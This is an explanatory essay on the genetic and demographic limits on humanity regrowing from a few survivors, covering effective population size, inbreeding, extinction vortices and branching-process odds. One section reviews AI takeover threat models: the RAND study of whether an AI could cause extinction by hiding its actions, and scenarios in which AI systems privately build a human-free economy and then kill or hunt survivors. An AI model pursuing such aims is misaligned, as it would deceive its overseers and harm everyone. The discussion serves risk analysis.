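# Genetic and demographic limits on human recovery from near-extinction

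## The question and the population biology it needs

Human recovery from near-extinction is the regrowth of humanity from a small remnant after a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The main question is whether a few hundred or a few thousand survivors would recover. To researchers who study which disasters could end the human species, a disaster that spares a few people differs from one that spares nobody mainly if those few have lasting descendants. Most of the concepts and formulas used to study the question come from conservation biologists, who have studied since around 1980 how small populations of animals and plants die out.

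### Where the figure of 100 people came from

A figure of about 100 people recurs in discussions of the question. The economist Robin Hanson (2007) introduced it in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, a book chapter published in 2008, while working on the statistics of disasters. The death tolls of wars, earthquakes and plagues seem to follow a power law, in which the chance of an event worse than severity s is proportional to s^−α, with α about 0.41 for war deaths. When α is below 1, the few largest events account for most of the expected deaths.

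Nobody has data on events that kill nearly everyone, so Hanson had to guess at that end of the curve. If people hardly differ in their ability to withstand a disaster, an event leaves either a great many alive or nobody, and small remnants almost never occur. If they differ a lot, through distance, stored wealth or health, the chance that fewer than s people remain follows a power law too, in proportion to s^α. In that case the number of people humanity needs in order to carry on feeds directly into the risk of extinction. Hanson's illustration has a 1 in 500,000 chance per year of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people, and halving the number required would cut the rate of fatal events by about 25%. On the same slope, a requirement of 10,000 people instead of 100 would make fatal events between six and seven times as frequent. (Hanson credits a cut from one thousand people to ten with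 a fiftyfold fall in the rate. That does not fit the 25% figure, which implies less than sevenfold.)

Much therefore depends on the threshold, which Hanson did not calculate. He noted that groups of about seventy seem to have colonised both Polynesia and the Americas, took 100 as "a reference point for analysis", and later called the choice somewhat arbitrary. He also made the figure conditional on a healthy environment, close contact between the survivors, and enough resources for them to move to a hunter-gatherer life. Survivors scattered across the Earth and unable to reach one another might need to number many thousands.

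Other papers soon repeated Hanson's claim without its conditions, presenting an assumption as a finding. Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, also from 2007, cites Hanson as arguing that a permanently occupied refuge of as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances, and adds that fewer than 100 founders peopled the Americas and Polynesia. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, reprints the passage as one of three representative proposals for refuges, places where a group is especially likely to survive a global catastrophe and help recovery afterwards.

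"Recovery" is also too broad a term, because it covers three separate outcomes. Survival means that some people are alive when the direct killing stops. Persistence means that their descendants are still there centuries later, at whatever number. Regrowth means a return to a large population. A group can achieve one of these and fail at the next. Beckstead wonders whether submarine crews have the right mix of sexes to repopulate, since an all-male crew of 100 could survive a catastrophe unharmed and leave no descendants. A group can also persist without regrowing. Sandberg (2011), in *homo sapiens as endangered species*, points out that a population under 2,000 that will eventually die out can still last for many centuries. This fits poorly with Hanson's simplifying assumption that any group below 100 disappears within a few generations and any group above it persists. A sharp threshold simplifies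 the algebra, but a real group's probability of persisting depends on its size and on how far ahead one looks.

Hanson expected population and productivity to return to modern levels within twenty thousand years, once the survivors could farm and share innovations. Matheny wrote of recovery taking thousands of years and thought this a small setback compared with extinction. The speed of regrowth hardly matters to either of them, but it matters a great deal for the genetics because genetic damage accumulates for as long as the population stays small.

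### Census size, effective size and drift

Census size (N) is the number of people alive in a population. It is usually the wrong measure for genetic purposes.

Every person carries two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and passes one of the two at random to each child. If a founder (an individual from whom a later population descends) has a single copy of a rare gene version and raises two children, there is a one in four chance that neither child inherits it. If neither does and no other founder carries that version, the population loses it permanently. The accumulated effect of such chance events is genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next. These events mostly cancel out in a large population but not in a small one, which loses genetic variation as a result.

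Geneticists often track the loss of genetic variation through heterozygosity (H), the share of gene positions at which an individual carries two different versions. In an idealised population of N breeders, heterozygosity falls by a fraction 1/(2N) each generation, so about 37% of the original level remains after 2N generations (Caughley 1994, *Directions in Conservation Biology*). An idealised population must keep a constant size, have equal numbers of males and females, mate at random, have generations that do not overlap, and vary in family size only by chance.

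No human group meets those terms, so biologists use effective population size (Ne), the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. In birds and mammals, Ne is typically a quarter to a half of the census size, according to Caughley. It is lower mainly because some individuals leave many more offspring than others. For a population of stable size, Ne is roughly 4N/(V + 2), where V is the variance in the number of offspring per parent. Parents in such a population average two offspring each, so if births were distributed at random, V would also be 2 and Ne would equal N. If V is 6, Ne is half of N.

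An uneven sex ratio among the breeders can do far more harm than that. With Nm breeding males and Nf breeding females, Ne is 4NmNf/(Nm + Nf), so five males and five females give an effective size of 10, while one male and nine females give 3.6. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* (Mergeay, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026) cites an early example from Sewall Wright, the geneticist who introduced the concept in 1931. Wright calculated that a horse breed of nearly 700 animals had an effective size of only two dozen, chiefly because a few stallions sired most of the foals.

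Small generations also affect effective size more than large ones. Over several generations, the effective size is close to the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation, which is the number of generations divided by the sum of 1/N for each. If a population has 1,000 breeders in three generations and 50 in a fourth, the ordinary average is about 760, but the harmonic mean is about 174. This is why a bottleneck, a period when a population is very small and all later descendants come from the few who bred, can leave a genetic mark long after numbers have recovered.

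Confusing effective population size with census size leads to errors in reasoning about human history, because the two may differ widely. *Local Extinction and Recolonization, Species Effective Population Size, and Modern Human Origins* (2009) compares an effective size of about 10,000 for ancient humans with a suggested census size of 500,000 to 1,000,000. Hanson's figure of seventy founders calls for the same care because geneticists inferred it from DNA, which does not give a head count.

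### The inbreeding coefficient

The inbreeding coefficient (F) is the probability that the two copies of a gene in one individual descend from the same ancestral copy. F is 0.25 for the child of a brother and sister whose parents were unrelated, 0.125 for the child of half-siblings, and 0.0625 for the child of first cousins.

In a small closed group F rises even if nobody ever marries a close relative, because after enough generations everybody is related to everybody else. The size of the rise follows from a short argument. An idealised population of Ne breeders contains 2Ne copies of each gene. Pick the two copies in a newborn child. With probability 1/(2Ne) both descend from the very same copy in the parents' generation. Otherwise they come from different copies, which may share an ancestor further back. The chance of escaping common descent therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/(2Ne)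 in every generation, and after t generations

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

Here t is the number of generations since the founders, and the formula assumes the founders were unrelated. F is also the average fraction of heterozygosity lost since then, so a population with F = 0.1 has kept 90% of its founders' heterozygosity.

If a refuge of 100 people had an effective size of 50 and stayed at that size for ten generations, or about 250 to 300 years, it would keep 99% of its variation each generation and 90.4% overall (0.99^10 = 0.904). F would reach about 0.096, making the average member more inbred than the child of first cousins but less inbred than the child of half-siblings. With an effective size of 25, the bottom of Caughley's range for 100 individuals, F would reach 0.18.

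If the same group began at an effective size of 50 and doubled every generation, the inbreeding added each generation would halve, and F would level off near 0.02. Almost all the inbreeding in the earlier case therefore came from staying small for ten generations. Caughley makes the general point that a short period of low numbers has little effect on heterozygosity.

### What "viable" means

Genetic loss is only one of the ways a small population can die out. In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer combined the risks in an influential definition of the minimum viable population (MVP). As reported in *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011), it is the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years despite the foreseeable effects of demographic, environmental and genetic chance and of natural catastrophes. The fuller wording in Rai (2003)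 applies to a given species in a given habitat, so the minimum for humans depends on where and how they live.

Shaffer acknowledged that both the 99% and the 1,000 years were arbitrary, and held that the acceptable level of risk was partly for society to decide. Later researchers mostly chose a 5% risk of extinction over 50 to 100 years. Shaffer's *Determining Minimum Viable Population Sizes for the Grizzly Bear* used a 95% chance of survival over 100 years and estimated a minimum of only 35 to 70 bears for Yellowstone.

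The two standards allow very different levels of risk. If the risk of extinction were the same every year, a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 years would allow a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per year. A 95% chance of surviving a century would allow about 1 in 2,000, some fifty times as much. At that higher risk, a population would have roughly a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 years. That may be tolerable for one herd among many, since animals from elsewhere can recolonise the area, but there would be no other people to replace the last humans on Earth.

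Shaffer's definition also requires only that a population persist, not that it grow. A settlement that stayed at about 500 people for a thousand years would count as viable, but hardly anyone who asks about human recovery would be satisfied with that outcome.

### How the threats feed one another

Demographic stochasticity is chance variation in who gives birth, who dies and which sex is born. A large population averages it out, but in a group with four women of childbearing age, two deaths and a run of sons can leave the group unable to recover. Environmental stochasticity is variation between good and bad years, which raise or lower everyone's chances together. A large population does not average this out, and a failed harvest can cut survival by the same proportion in a village and in a nation. Catastrophes are extreme cases of environmental stochasticity, and Caughley suggests that biologists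 might drop the distinction between the two. Genetic stochasticity is drift and the inbreeding that accompanies it.

Michael Gilpin and Michael Soulé argued in 1986 that these processes reinforce one another as a population shrinks, and coined the term "extinction vortex" for the result. In Caughley's account of the genetic part of this loop, relatives mate more often once a population becomes too small. Their offspring have lower heterozygosity, which exposes recessive genes that do harm only when a person inherits two copies. Fertility then falls and deaths rise, which shrinks the population further and makes mating between relatives even more common.

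The other threats enter the loop at several points. Suppose a bad winter kills a third of a group of 100. Chance now has a larger effect on births and deaths among the 67 survivors, and may leave too few women or too few men. That imbalance lowers the effective size, which speeds up inbreeding. If some children then die from inbreeding, the group grows more slowly and may still be below its old size when the next bad winter comes. These processes run at very different speeds, however. A harvest fails in a season, whereas the genetic loop has little effect until numbers have stayed low for several generations, which for humans means a century or more.

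Direct evidence for the vortex is thin because few biologists have followed a wild population to extinction. Fagan and Holmes (2006), in *Quantifying the extinction vortex*, searched widely and found ten vertebrate populations with at least twelve years of annual counts ending in extinction: five of birds, two of mammals, two of turtles and one of salmon. In the nine land populations, the declines grew steeper towards the end. The fitted rate of decline was about 15% a year ten years before extinction and about 37% in the final year. Leaving out each population's last drop flattens the trend considerably but does not remove it. The yearly changes also became more erratic, and a given number of animals sustained a population for less time in the last decade than the same number had earlier. Four of the ten populations never increased again after falling below 50.

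Gilpin and Soulé predicted this pattern, but it does not show that their mechanism produced it. Fagan and Holmes had no genetic data, and they suspected that disease had caused the decline of their wild dogs and that human harvesting had caused the decline of their turtles. They also selected their ten populations for having died out, so their data cannot show how often populations of that size survive.

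Caughley's more basic objection was that much of the theory treats smallness as a cause when it is usually an effect, and so answers only a trivial question: "how long will the population persist if nothing unusual happens?" Most endangered species are in trouble because something external, such as a predator or the loss of habitat, keeps reducing their numbers, and the remedy is to find and stop it. Flather and colleagues agree that size is only marginally relevant to a population in rapid and continuous decline. The same applies to people. The formulas describe the problem facing five hundred survivors of a pandemic that has ended. If the pathogen is still spreading, even ten thousand survivors face a different problem, and their number is a poor guide to their chances.

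## Who would be left after an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe

Two disasters with the same death toll can leave very different chances of recovery. Recovery also depends on where the survivors live, their ages and sexes, and whether whatever killed everyone else is still a danger to them.

### How many people, and how far apart

With about 8 billion people alive today, a death rate of 99.99% would leave about 800,000 survivors, 99.999% would leave about 80,000, and 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. Each extra nine cuts the number of survivors by nine-tenths, even though the death rate barely changes.

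If 800,000 survivors lived in 16,000 bands of 50, each band would have about 8,100 of the Earth's roughly 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land. If the bands were evenly spaced, the nearest neighbours would be about 90 km away (the square root of 8,100). With 80,000 survivors the distance would be about 285 km, and with 8,000 about 900 km. A healthy adult who knows which way to go can walk 90 km in less than a week.

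The total number of survivors is a poor guide to the prospects of people in isolated bands. In a single connected population of 800,000, inbreeding over ten generations would be negligible. If the same people were split into 16,000 isolated bands that each stayed at 50 members, with an effective size of 12 to 25, each band would reach an inbreeding coefficient of roughly 0.18 to 0.34 in the same time. At the upper end, the average member would be more inbred than the child of a brother and sister. Other bands would make no difference to this unless somebody from them married into the group. Each band would also be exposed to chance deaths, uneven sex ratios at birth and difficulty finding mates.

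Assuming that survivors would be evenly spaced is pessimistic, because people already cluster in cities. If everyone had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving, a metropolitan area of 20 million would have about 2,000 survivors, while a town of 10,000 would have about one. At a death rate of 99.9999%, the metropolitan area would have about 20.

How people survive also affects who is left. If a rare natural resistance saved people at random, some 200,000 of the 800,000 survivors would be women of childbearing age, since women between 15 and 49 make up about a quarter of the world's population. That is plenty for recovery. But about 60,000 survivors would be children under five, and hardly any would have a living parent. Most would soon die unless strangers found them, so fewer people would survive than the disease's death rate implies. If resistance ran in families, more relatives would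 survive together.

Isolation, by contrast, can spare a whole community. An island or remote village that the disease never reaches keeps its families, skills and normal mix of ages, unlike a ship or a workplace. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical robotics company that uses biological weapons in a war with governments and keeps a vaccine for its own employees. If such a vaccine worked, the survivors would be mostly adults, with the same sex ratio as the company's workforce.

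### When extinction becomes more likely than not

In research funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez estimated the chance that a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She considered extinction "fairly unlikely" with 800,000 survivors, even if the catastrophe also wrecked infrastructure and cooled the climate for some years. Without either effect, her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

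Much of her optimism comes from the number of separate groups. If each of n groups has a probability p of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is p^n. With 800 groups of 1,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out, humanity would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction. With 80 groups of 10,000 people and the same 99% chance for each, the chance of extinction would be 45%.

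The formula also provides a check on her turning point. If survivors live in groups of 1,000, an even chance of extinction requires each group to have about a 99.1% chance of failing when 80,000 people are left, and about a 92% chance when 8,000 are left. Her estimate is therefore very pessimistic about groups of this size. That pessimism may be right after a severe catastrophe, but the formula cannot confirm it, because p is a guess.

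The calculation's other weak point is its assumption that the groups survive or fail independently. Rodriguez acknowledges that it understates the risk if their fates are linked. A 5% chance of one event that kills every group would raise the risk for the 800 groups from 0.03% to just over 5%, and no number of additional groups could bring it below 5%. A group of ten is also surely more likely to fail than a group of a thousand, but the calculation holds p fixed, which makes it seem always safer to split people into ever smaller groups.

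Rodriguez takes the minimum viable population to be 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Her definition is narrower than Shaffer's because it covers only the number needed for genetic diversity, and she deals with natural disasters separately. The bottom of her range matches the 100 that Hanson used as a reference point.

Smaller groups would therefore have to find one another. Rodriguez estimates that a band of ten among 800,000 survivors would have to cross an area the size of Oxfordshire to meet another band, and a group of 100 would have to cross one the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. She expects many to manage this within a generation, since people would converge on water, roads and cities, and could drive until the petrol degraded after about five years and the diesel after about ten. They could also light beacons or repair radios. But she leaves mountains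 and oceans out of her calculation and assumes that the survivors want to meet. After a pandemic they might fear strangers, though she thinks the advantages of living in larger groups would overcome this fear within years or decades.

She also expects droughts, disease and other shocks to cut the 800,000 to tens of thousands over the following decades. The same proportional loss would reduce 80,000 people to a few thousand, and 8,000 to a few hundred, which is within her range for the minimum viable population. This is consistent with where she puts her turning point, although she presents it as a judgement and does not derive it this way. She reports spending only about an hour each on whether the groups would meet and whether natural shocks would wipe them out. She leaves out a second global catastrophe and the effects of centuries of stagnation, so her estimate covers survival over a few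 decades and is little guide to regrowth.

### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND in May 2025, examines whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

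The team found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence, people are too numerous and widely dispersed for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not determine whether a pathogen attack was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a higher death rate was possible, but an attacker would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

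Heating the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Enough industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. The carrying capacity (K), the largest population that the available land, food or shelter can support, would then fall to zero, and humanity would die out whether eight thousand or eight million people initially survived.

Vermeer concludes that human extinction would be extremely hard for an AI to cause but cannot be ruled out. The AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. It would need to operate without them because the initial attack would leave survivors, and an AI that depended on power stations run by people could not go after those survivors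 once the power failed.

Vermeer's few thousand and Rodriguez's turning point are compatible because they apply to different situations. A few thousand people in contact with one another might well recover, even if several thousand scattered over several continents, after losing most of their number to hunger and disease, might not. Vermeer's article contains no calculation for his figure. The report's view of the long run is more cautious. As The Sociable quotes it, extinction could remain a high risk even with a viable surviving population, because that population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe".

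### Whether an AI would come back for the survivors

Critics of the RAND study replied that it had tested the wrong thing, because an AI that could first take control would not need a weapon capable of killing everyone. Taking control usually requires far fewer deaths. The Netherlands, with about 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed around 1,000. An AI in secure control could kill the remaining people later by any method, however slow.

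RAND's list of requirements partly covers this, since it includes an AI's ability to keep operating after human society collapses. The disagreement is about how hard that requirement is to meet. Isolated survivors have a good chance of outlasting an AI that has to strike while it still depends on people, but not one that has already built an economy of robots. In one scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, a war kills a large part of humanity, and the survivors live comfortably under AI rule while the AI systems privately build an economy that needs no people. The systems then use the remaining humans as raw material. In another, nobody intends to kill anyone, but machines gradually cover the farmland with solar panels and most of the remaining people starve.

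Forecasters who doubt that AI will cause extinction tend to emphasise how hard it would be to kill everyone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who thought this was perhaps the most common argument. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a different reason to expect survivors, which is that an AI might care slightly about keeping people alive, or might gain something by doing so. Keeping them alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The post's estimates are that, if AI systems take over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years, and about half of all people would die on average.

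These are guesses, as the post makes clear, and they depend heavily on that small amount of concern. The post puts the likelihood of such concern at about 85%, while a reader who replied puts it at 10 to 15% at most. The forecast's average also includes the 25% of cases that end in extinction. In the other 75%, about 35% of people die on average, which leaves over 5 billion. A remnant of a few thousand is possible but not typical in this forecast.

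In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Vermeer had described forecasters as often predicting only 0 to 10% by 2100. Both figures are for extinction itself, so neither indicates how many people would survive a catastrophe that fell short of it.

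### Three kinds of continuing threat

A pathogen that lives only in people dies out when the survivors are immune or too scattered to infect one another. Population size, counted as the number of people who can reach one another, affects the outcome more here than in other catastrophes, because the land is still habitable and the survivors can live for a time on what the dead left behind. Rodriguez calculates that even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 800,000 people at least 50 years, though much would spoil long before then. But the isolation that ends an epidemic also keeps small groups apart. If a group waits ten years before meeting anyone else, a woman who was 32 at the start will have few fertile years left.

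Some biological hazards might not die out on their own. Mirror bacteria, for example, are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune defences might fail to recognise them, and they could persist in soil and water and infect animals and crops as well as people. Recovery would then depend on whether births could offset the additional deaths. Let r be the yearly proportional growth rate the surviving population would have without the hazard, and h the additional yearly death rate. The population grows at r − h, so it shrinks if h is larger than r, whatever its starting size.

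At a net loss of 5% a year, 8,000 people would fall to 50 in about a century, and 800,000 would take a little under two centuries, so starting with a hundred times as many people would add only about 90 years. That time could be valuable if the hazard faded or somebody found a defence, but a larger starting population would not by itself prevent extinction. If people could live safely only inside sealed shelters, the carrying capacity, K, would be the number of places in them. A group there could not reduce its genetic problems by growing beyond that number, and its size would matter more the longer it had to stay inside.

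Population size matters least against an adversary that seeks out survivors. If it destroyed a tenth of the remaining bands each year and no new ones formed, 16,000 bands would fall to one in about 92 years, and 160 bands would do so in about 48. Population growth might increase the danger, since a village with fields and smoke is easier to find than a family in a forest.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development from 2025, has an ending in which a biological attack kills most people within hours and drones then kill the few left in bunkers and submarines. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario gives only one side the benefits of advanced AI, and that extinction is far less certain if the defenders have them too. If that is right, the survivors' best protection is an effective defence, and a larger refuge without one would mostly delay their deaths. If an AI kept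 some people alive, it would also control how many there were and whether they could have children.

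## How fast survivors can multiply, and how chance can end a small group

Once the killing has stopped, a group's future depends on how many daughters each woman has who grow up to become mothers. The average sets how fast the group grows or shrinks, but chance variation around it can end a small group even when the average is high enough for growth.

### What sets the growth rate

Let m be the average number of daughters per woman who survive to have children themselves. To find m, multiply births per woman by the share of babies who are girls (about 0.49) and by the fraction of girls who live to become mothers. If women are on average T years old when they give birth, the yearly growth rate is roughly

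r = ln(m)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm and T is typically about 28 years. When m is exactly 1, each woman replaces herself and r is zero.

In rich countries, a population replaces itself at about 2.1 births per woman. Hayford, Lindberg and Stevenson explain in *How Do We Know When Fertility Is Too Low?* that the figure is slightly above two because some children die before maturity and slightly more boys than girls are born. Where only half of all children live to reproduce, replacement takes about four births per woman, the rough rule that *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* (2026) applies to foragers. With six births under the same conditions, each woman has on average about 1.47 daughters who live to reproduce (m), and the population grows about 1.4% a year.

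Lower mortality can speed population growth as much as extra births can. In *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox*, Gurven and Davison (2019) compared birth and death rates in ten small-scale societies. Two of them, the Ju/'hoansi foragers of southern Africa and Aboriginal people in Australia's Northern Territory, had the same fertility of 4.3 births per woman. Life expectancy was 34 years among the Ju/'hoansi, whose population grew by 0.17% a year and would take about 400 years to double. In the Northern Territory, life expectancy was 50 years and the population grew by 1.66% a year, enough to double in about 42 years. A group of survivors who remembered enough medicine to keep most of their children alive could therefore grow about ten times as fast at the same fertility.

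The formula assumes a settled mix of ages, which survivors may not have. Women of childbearing age usually make up a quarter of a group, so a group of 100 would have about 25. If each had six births over 35 years, the group would have about four babies a year. A ship's company of 100 with only ten such women would have fewer than two a year, perhaps too few to offset its deaths. If it later grew at 2% a year, the shortage of women would have set it back about 45 years. Women near 40 will add fewer births than their number suggests, since most of their childbearing years are over, while girls will add none at first but many later.

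### How fast real communities have grown

To grow from 100 people to 8 billion, a population must increase 80-million-fold, which takes 18.2/r years at an annual growth rate of r. At 2% a year, this takes about 900 years. At 0.1%, roughly the world's average between the years 1000 and 1500, it takes about 18,000 years, close to the 20,000 that Hanson allowed for recovery.

| Community | Births per woman | Growth per year | Years from 100 people to 8 billion |
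|---|---|---|---|
| Ju/'hoansi (foragers) | 4.3 | 0.17% | 10,700 |
| Hadza (foragers) | 6.2 | 1.38% | 1,320 |
| Ache (foragers) | 8.2 | 2.64% | 690 |
| Pre-industrial farmers (model) | 4.9 | 1.76% | 1,030 |
| Tsimane (foragers who also farm) | 9.2 | 3.81% | 480 |
| Hutterites, 1880–2024 | over 10, later 4.8 | 3.5% | 530 |

The Hutterites, a communal Christian group in North America, grew from about 400 people in 1880 to 58,392 in 2024, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. Hutterite women averaged more than ten births until the mid-twentieth century. *High Fertility of Old Colony Mennonites in Mexico* (Felt, Ridley and colleagues, 1990) reports similarly high fertility, with a median of 9.5 births among Mennonite women over 45.

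Both communities had access to farmland, markets and doctors. If women each had ten children and half of those children died, the population would still grow by about 3% a year, but hungry women conceive less often. *Linking Nutrition, Maturation and Aging* reports that even seasonal food shortages in poor countries cut conceptions by 30% to 50%. A 40% cut would reduce ten births to six and annual growth from about 3% to 1.4%.

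The farmers in the table come from a model in *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014), which shows how such growth ends. Twenty settlers arrive on 1,000 hectares of empty farmland, where they can at first grow three times the food they need. They multiply at 1.76% a year for 346 years with no sign of trouble. Then food runs short, births fall and deaths rise, and within another forty years growth has almost stopped. The population settles at about 13,500 people, who eat two-thirds of what they need and live 30 years on average instead of 45. At the same growth rate, forty settlers would reach the shortage only 39 years sooner. To keep growing, the population has to spread to new land or produce more food on the land it has.

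Growth rates estimated from archaeological evidence are far lower, but they measure long-term change rather than how fast a population grows between crashes. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) lists rates of 0.26% to 2% a year for recent foragers, while most long-run estimates from radiocarbon dates are near 0.04%, a rate at which 100 people would need about 45,000 years to reach 8 billion. In the paper's simulation of a population that repeatedly boomed and crashed, radiocarbon dates blurred the swings and recovered only the slow change in average size, which depended on how much food the land supplied. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Scandinavia, from before large-scale reindeer herding, show growth of 1% to 3% a year between crashes. Survivors on empty land would start in a growth phase, so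 the higher rates are the better guide to their first century or two, and the lower rates to their long-term growth if they remain hunter-gatherers.

### Whether survivors would have enough children

All these communities expected large families, unlike most people today. A woman who planned on one or two children before a catastrophe may not want five after it, and her daughters would grow up with her example. Losing medicine would also bring back high child mortality at once. If women had three births each and half the children died, m would be about 0.73, and each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the last.

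Current fertility makes this a serious worry. Gietel-Basten and Pardo observe in *The end of lowest-low as we knew it* that rates of 1.3 births per woman or below were confined to a few European countries in the early 2000s but have become widespread. Even with today's child survival, 100 people averaging 1.3 births per woman would have about 24 descendants in the third generation. Fertility also does not seem to recover by itself. According to a summary by IIASA, a research institute in Austria, a 2026 commentary by Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois finds no support in the data for the belief that fertility rebounds as societies develop. However, their evidence concerns countries growing richer, so it is of little use for predicting fertility among people who suddenly become poor.

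Past disasters give mixed evidence about whether populations rebound quickly. Births in China fell during the famine of 1959 to 1961 and jumped afterwards, but within a few years fertility resumed its earlier decline. Europe's population took a long time to recover from the Black Death, partly because plague kept coming back. Ireland's famine in the 1840s began a long fall in population, with heavy emigration and no obvious surge in births. None of these societies had small families when disaster struck, so their experience cannot settle how a modern society with small families would respond.

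Births could rise because contraceptives would run out, pensions would vanish, and children would be useful on a farm. Large families could also become a bigger share of the population. Suppose 900 of 1,000 survivors have today's low fertility of 1.3 children per woman, with good child survival, and the other 100 double every generation. After three generations the first group has about 210 descendants and the second has 800, so the total is back where it began and most people come from large families. The population recovers this way only if children from large families also have large families. Hutterite colonies kept 98% of their members into the 1970s, yet births per woman still fell to 4.8 by 1990. A remnant of many thousands could survive shrinking for a few generations while large families became normal again, but a group of 100 probably could not.

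### How a line dies out by chance

Mathematicians calculate the effect of demographic stochasticity with a branching process. It starts with one woman and includes only daughters who survive to breed. She has no such daughters with probability p₀, one with probability p₁, and so on. Each daughter then has daughters with the same probabilities, independently of everyone else.

Let q be the probability that the woman's line eventually dies out. If she has no daughters, it ends at once. If she has one, it ends with probability q, since the daughter is now in the position her mother was in. If she has two, both of their lines must fail, which has probability q². Adding up the cases gives

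q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

If the number of daughters follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for events that occur independently at a steady average rate, this simplifies to

q = e^(−m(1−q))

The value q = 1 always satisfies the equation. When m is 1 or less, it is the only solution, so the line is certain to die out. When m is above 1, there is a second, smaller solution, which is the probability that the line dies out. For m = 1.1, this is about 0.82, so most women's lines die out even though the population is growing. In that population, a third of women have no surviving daughter.

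If each woman's line dies out with probability q, the lines of all n women die out with probability q^n (Bruss, 2021, *Galton-Watson processes and their role as building blocks for branching processes*). For 50 women, that probability is about 1 in 16,000 if they average 1.1 daughters each (m = 1.1), but 37% if they average 1.01.

| Surviving daughters per woman (m) | Growth per year | Chance that one line fails (q) | Women needed to cut the risk to 1 in 10,000 |
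|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.04% | 0.98 | about 460 |
| 1.1 | 0.34% | 0.82 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 1.4% | 0.42 | 11 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.20 | 6 |

When m, the average number of surviving daughters per woman, is slightly above replacement (m = 1), the chance that every female line dies out is roughly e^(−2n(m−1)), where n is the number of women. Doubling the number of women therefore helps as much as doubling the margin above replacement, but the margin is much easier to multiply. Raising m from 1.01 to 1.1 takes one extra surviving daughter for every eleven women and helps about as much as having ten times as many women. If m stays below 1, the group eventually dies out no matter how many women it starts with.

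Bruss also notes that a population that dies out will very probably do so early. If the 50 women with m = 1.1 become 100, the remaining risk of extinction is below 1 in 100 million. If they dwindle to ten, the risk is 14%, however long the group has already lasted.

That safety depends on the population being free to grow. Bruss recounts a theorem, proved by Andrei Zubkov in 1970, which implies that a population with a fixed ceiling on its numbers is certain to die out eventually, even when m is above 1. This can take an enormously long time, because the danger falls exponentially as the ceiling rises, but a group in a sealed shelter with room for ten women would not last long. Like the earlier formula for separate groups, q^n leaves out disasters that strike everyone at once.

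### Does survival take 2.7 children per woman?

The calculation so far assumes that every woman can find a partner. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) models both sexes and concludes that fertility must exceed 2.7 children per woman to avoid extinction. Fortune (2025) presented this as the new replacement level to aim for.

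The model begins with one woman and one man. The number of children each woman has follows a Poisson distribution, each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and in the basic case no child dies. Women can have children as long as the population has males, and the line ends when a generation has no males or no females. Cuaresma and colleagues report that extinction is certain at any fertility up to an average of about 2.7 children per woman.

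This conflicts with a theorem more than fifty years older. Daley (1968), in *Extinction conditions for certain bisexual Galton–Watson branching processes*, worked out when a two-sex population is certain to die out. Hull (2003), in *A Survey of the Literature Associated with the Bisexual Galton-Watson Branching Process*, gives the two main results. If one man can father the children of every woman, extinction is certain only when women average one daughter or fewer. If people form strict couples, extinction is certain only when the average number of daughters or the average number of sons is one or fewer. With equal numbers of boys and girls and no child deaths, both thresholds are 2.0 children per woman. The first rule matches the model Cuaresma and colleagues describe, so their threshold should also have been 2.0.

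Cuaresma and colleagues' own simulations are consistent with Daley's result. Six of 100 lines kept growing at 2.1 children per woman, and one did at 2.05. No line could grow forever if extinction were certain, yet Cuaresma and colleagues call these lines exceptions that persist despite a 100% probability of extinction. The simple branching process, which assumes there are always enough men, predicts that about nine lines in 100 will survive at 2.1 children per woman. The need for a son in every generation lowers that number, so six is a reasonable result for a population just above its true threshold.

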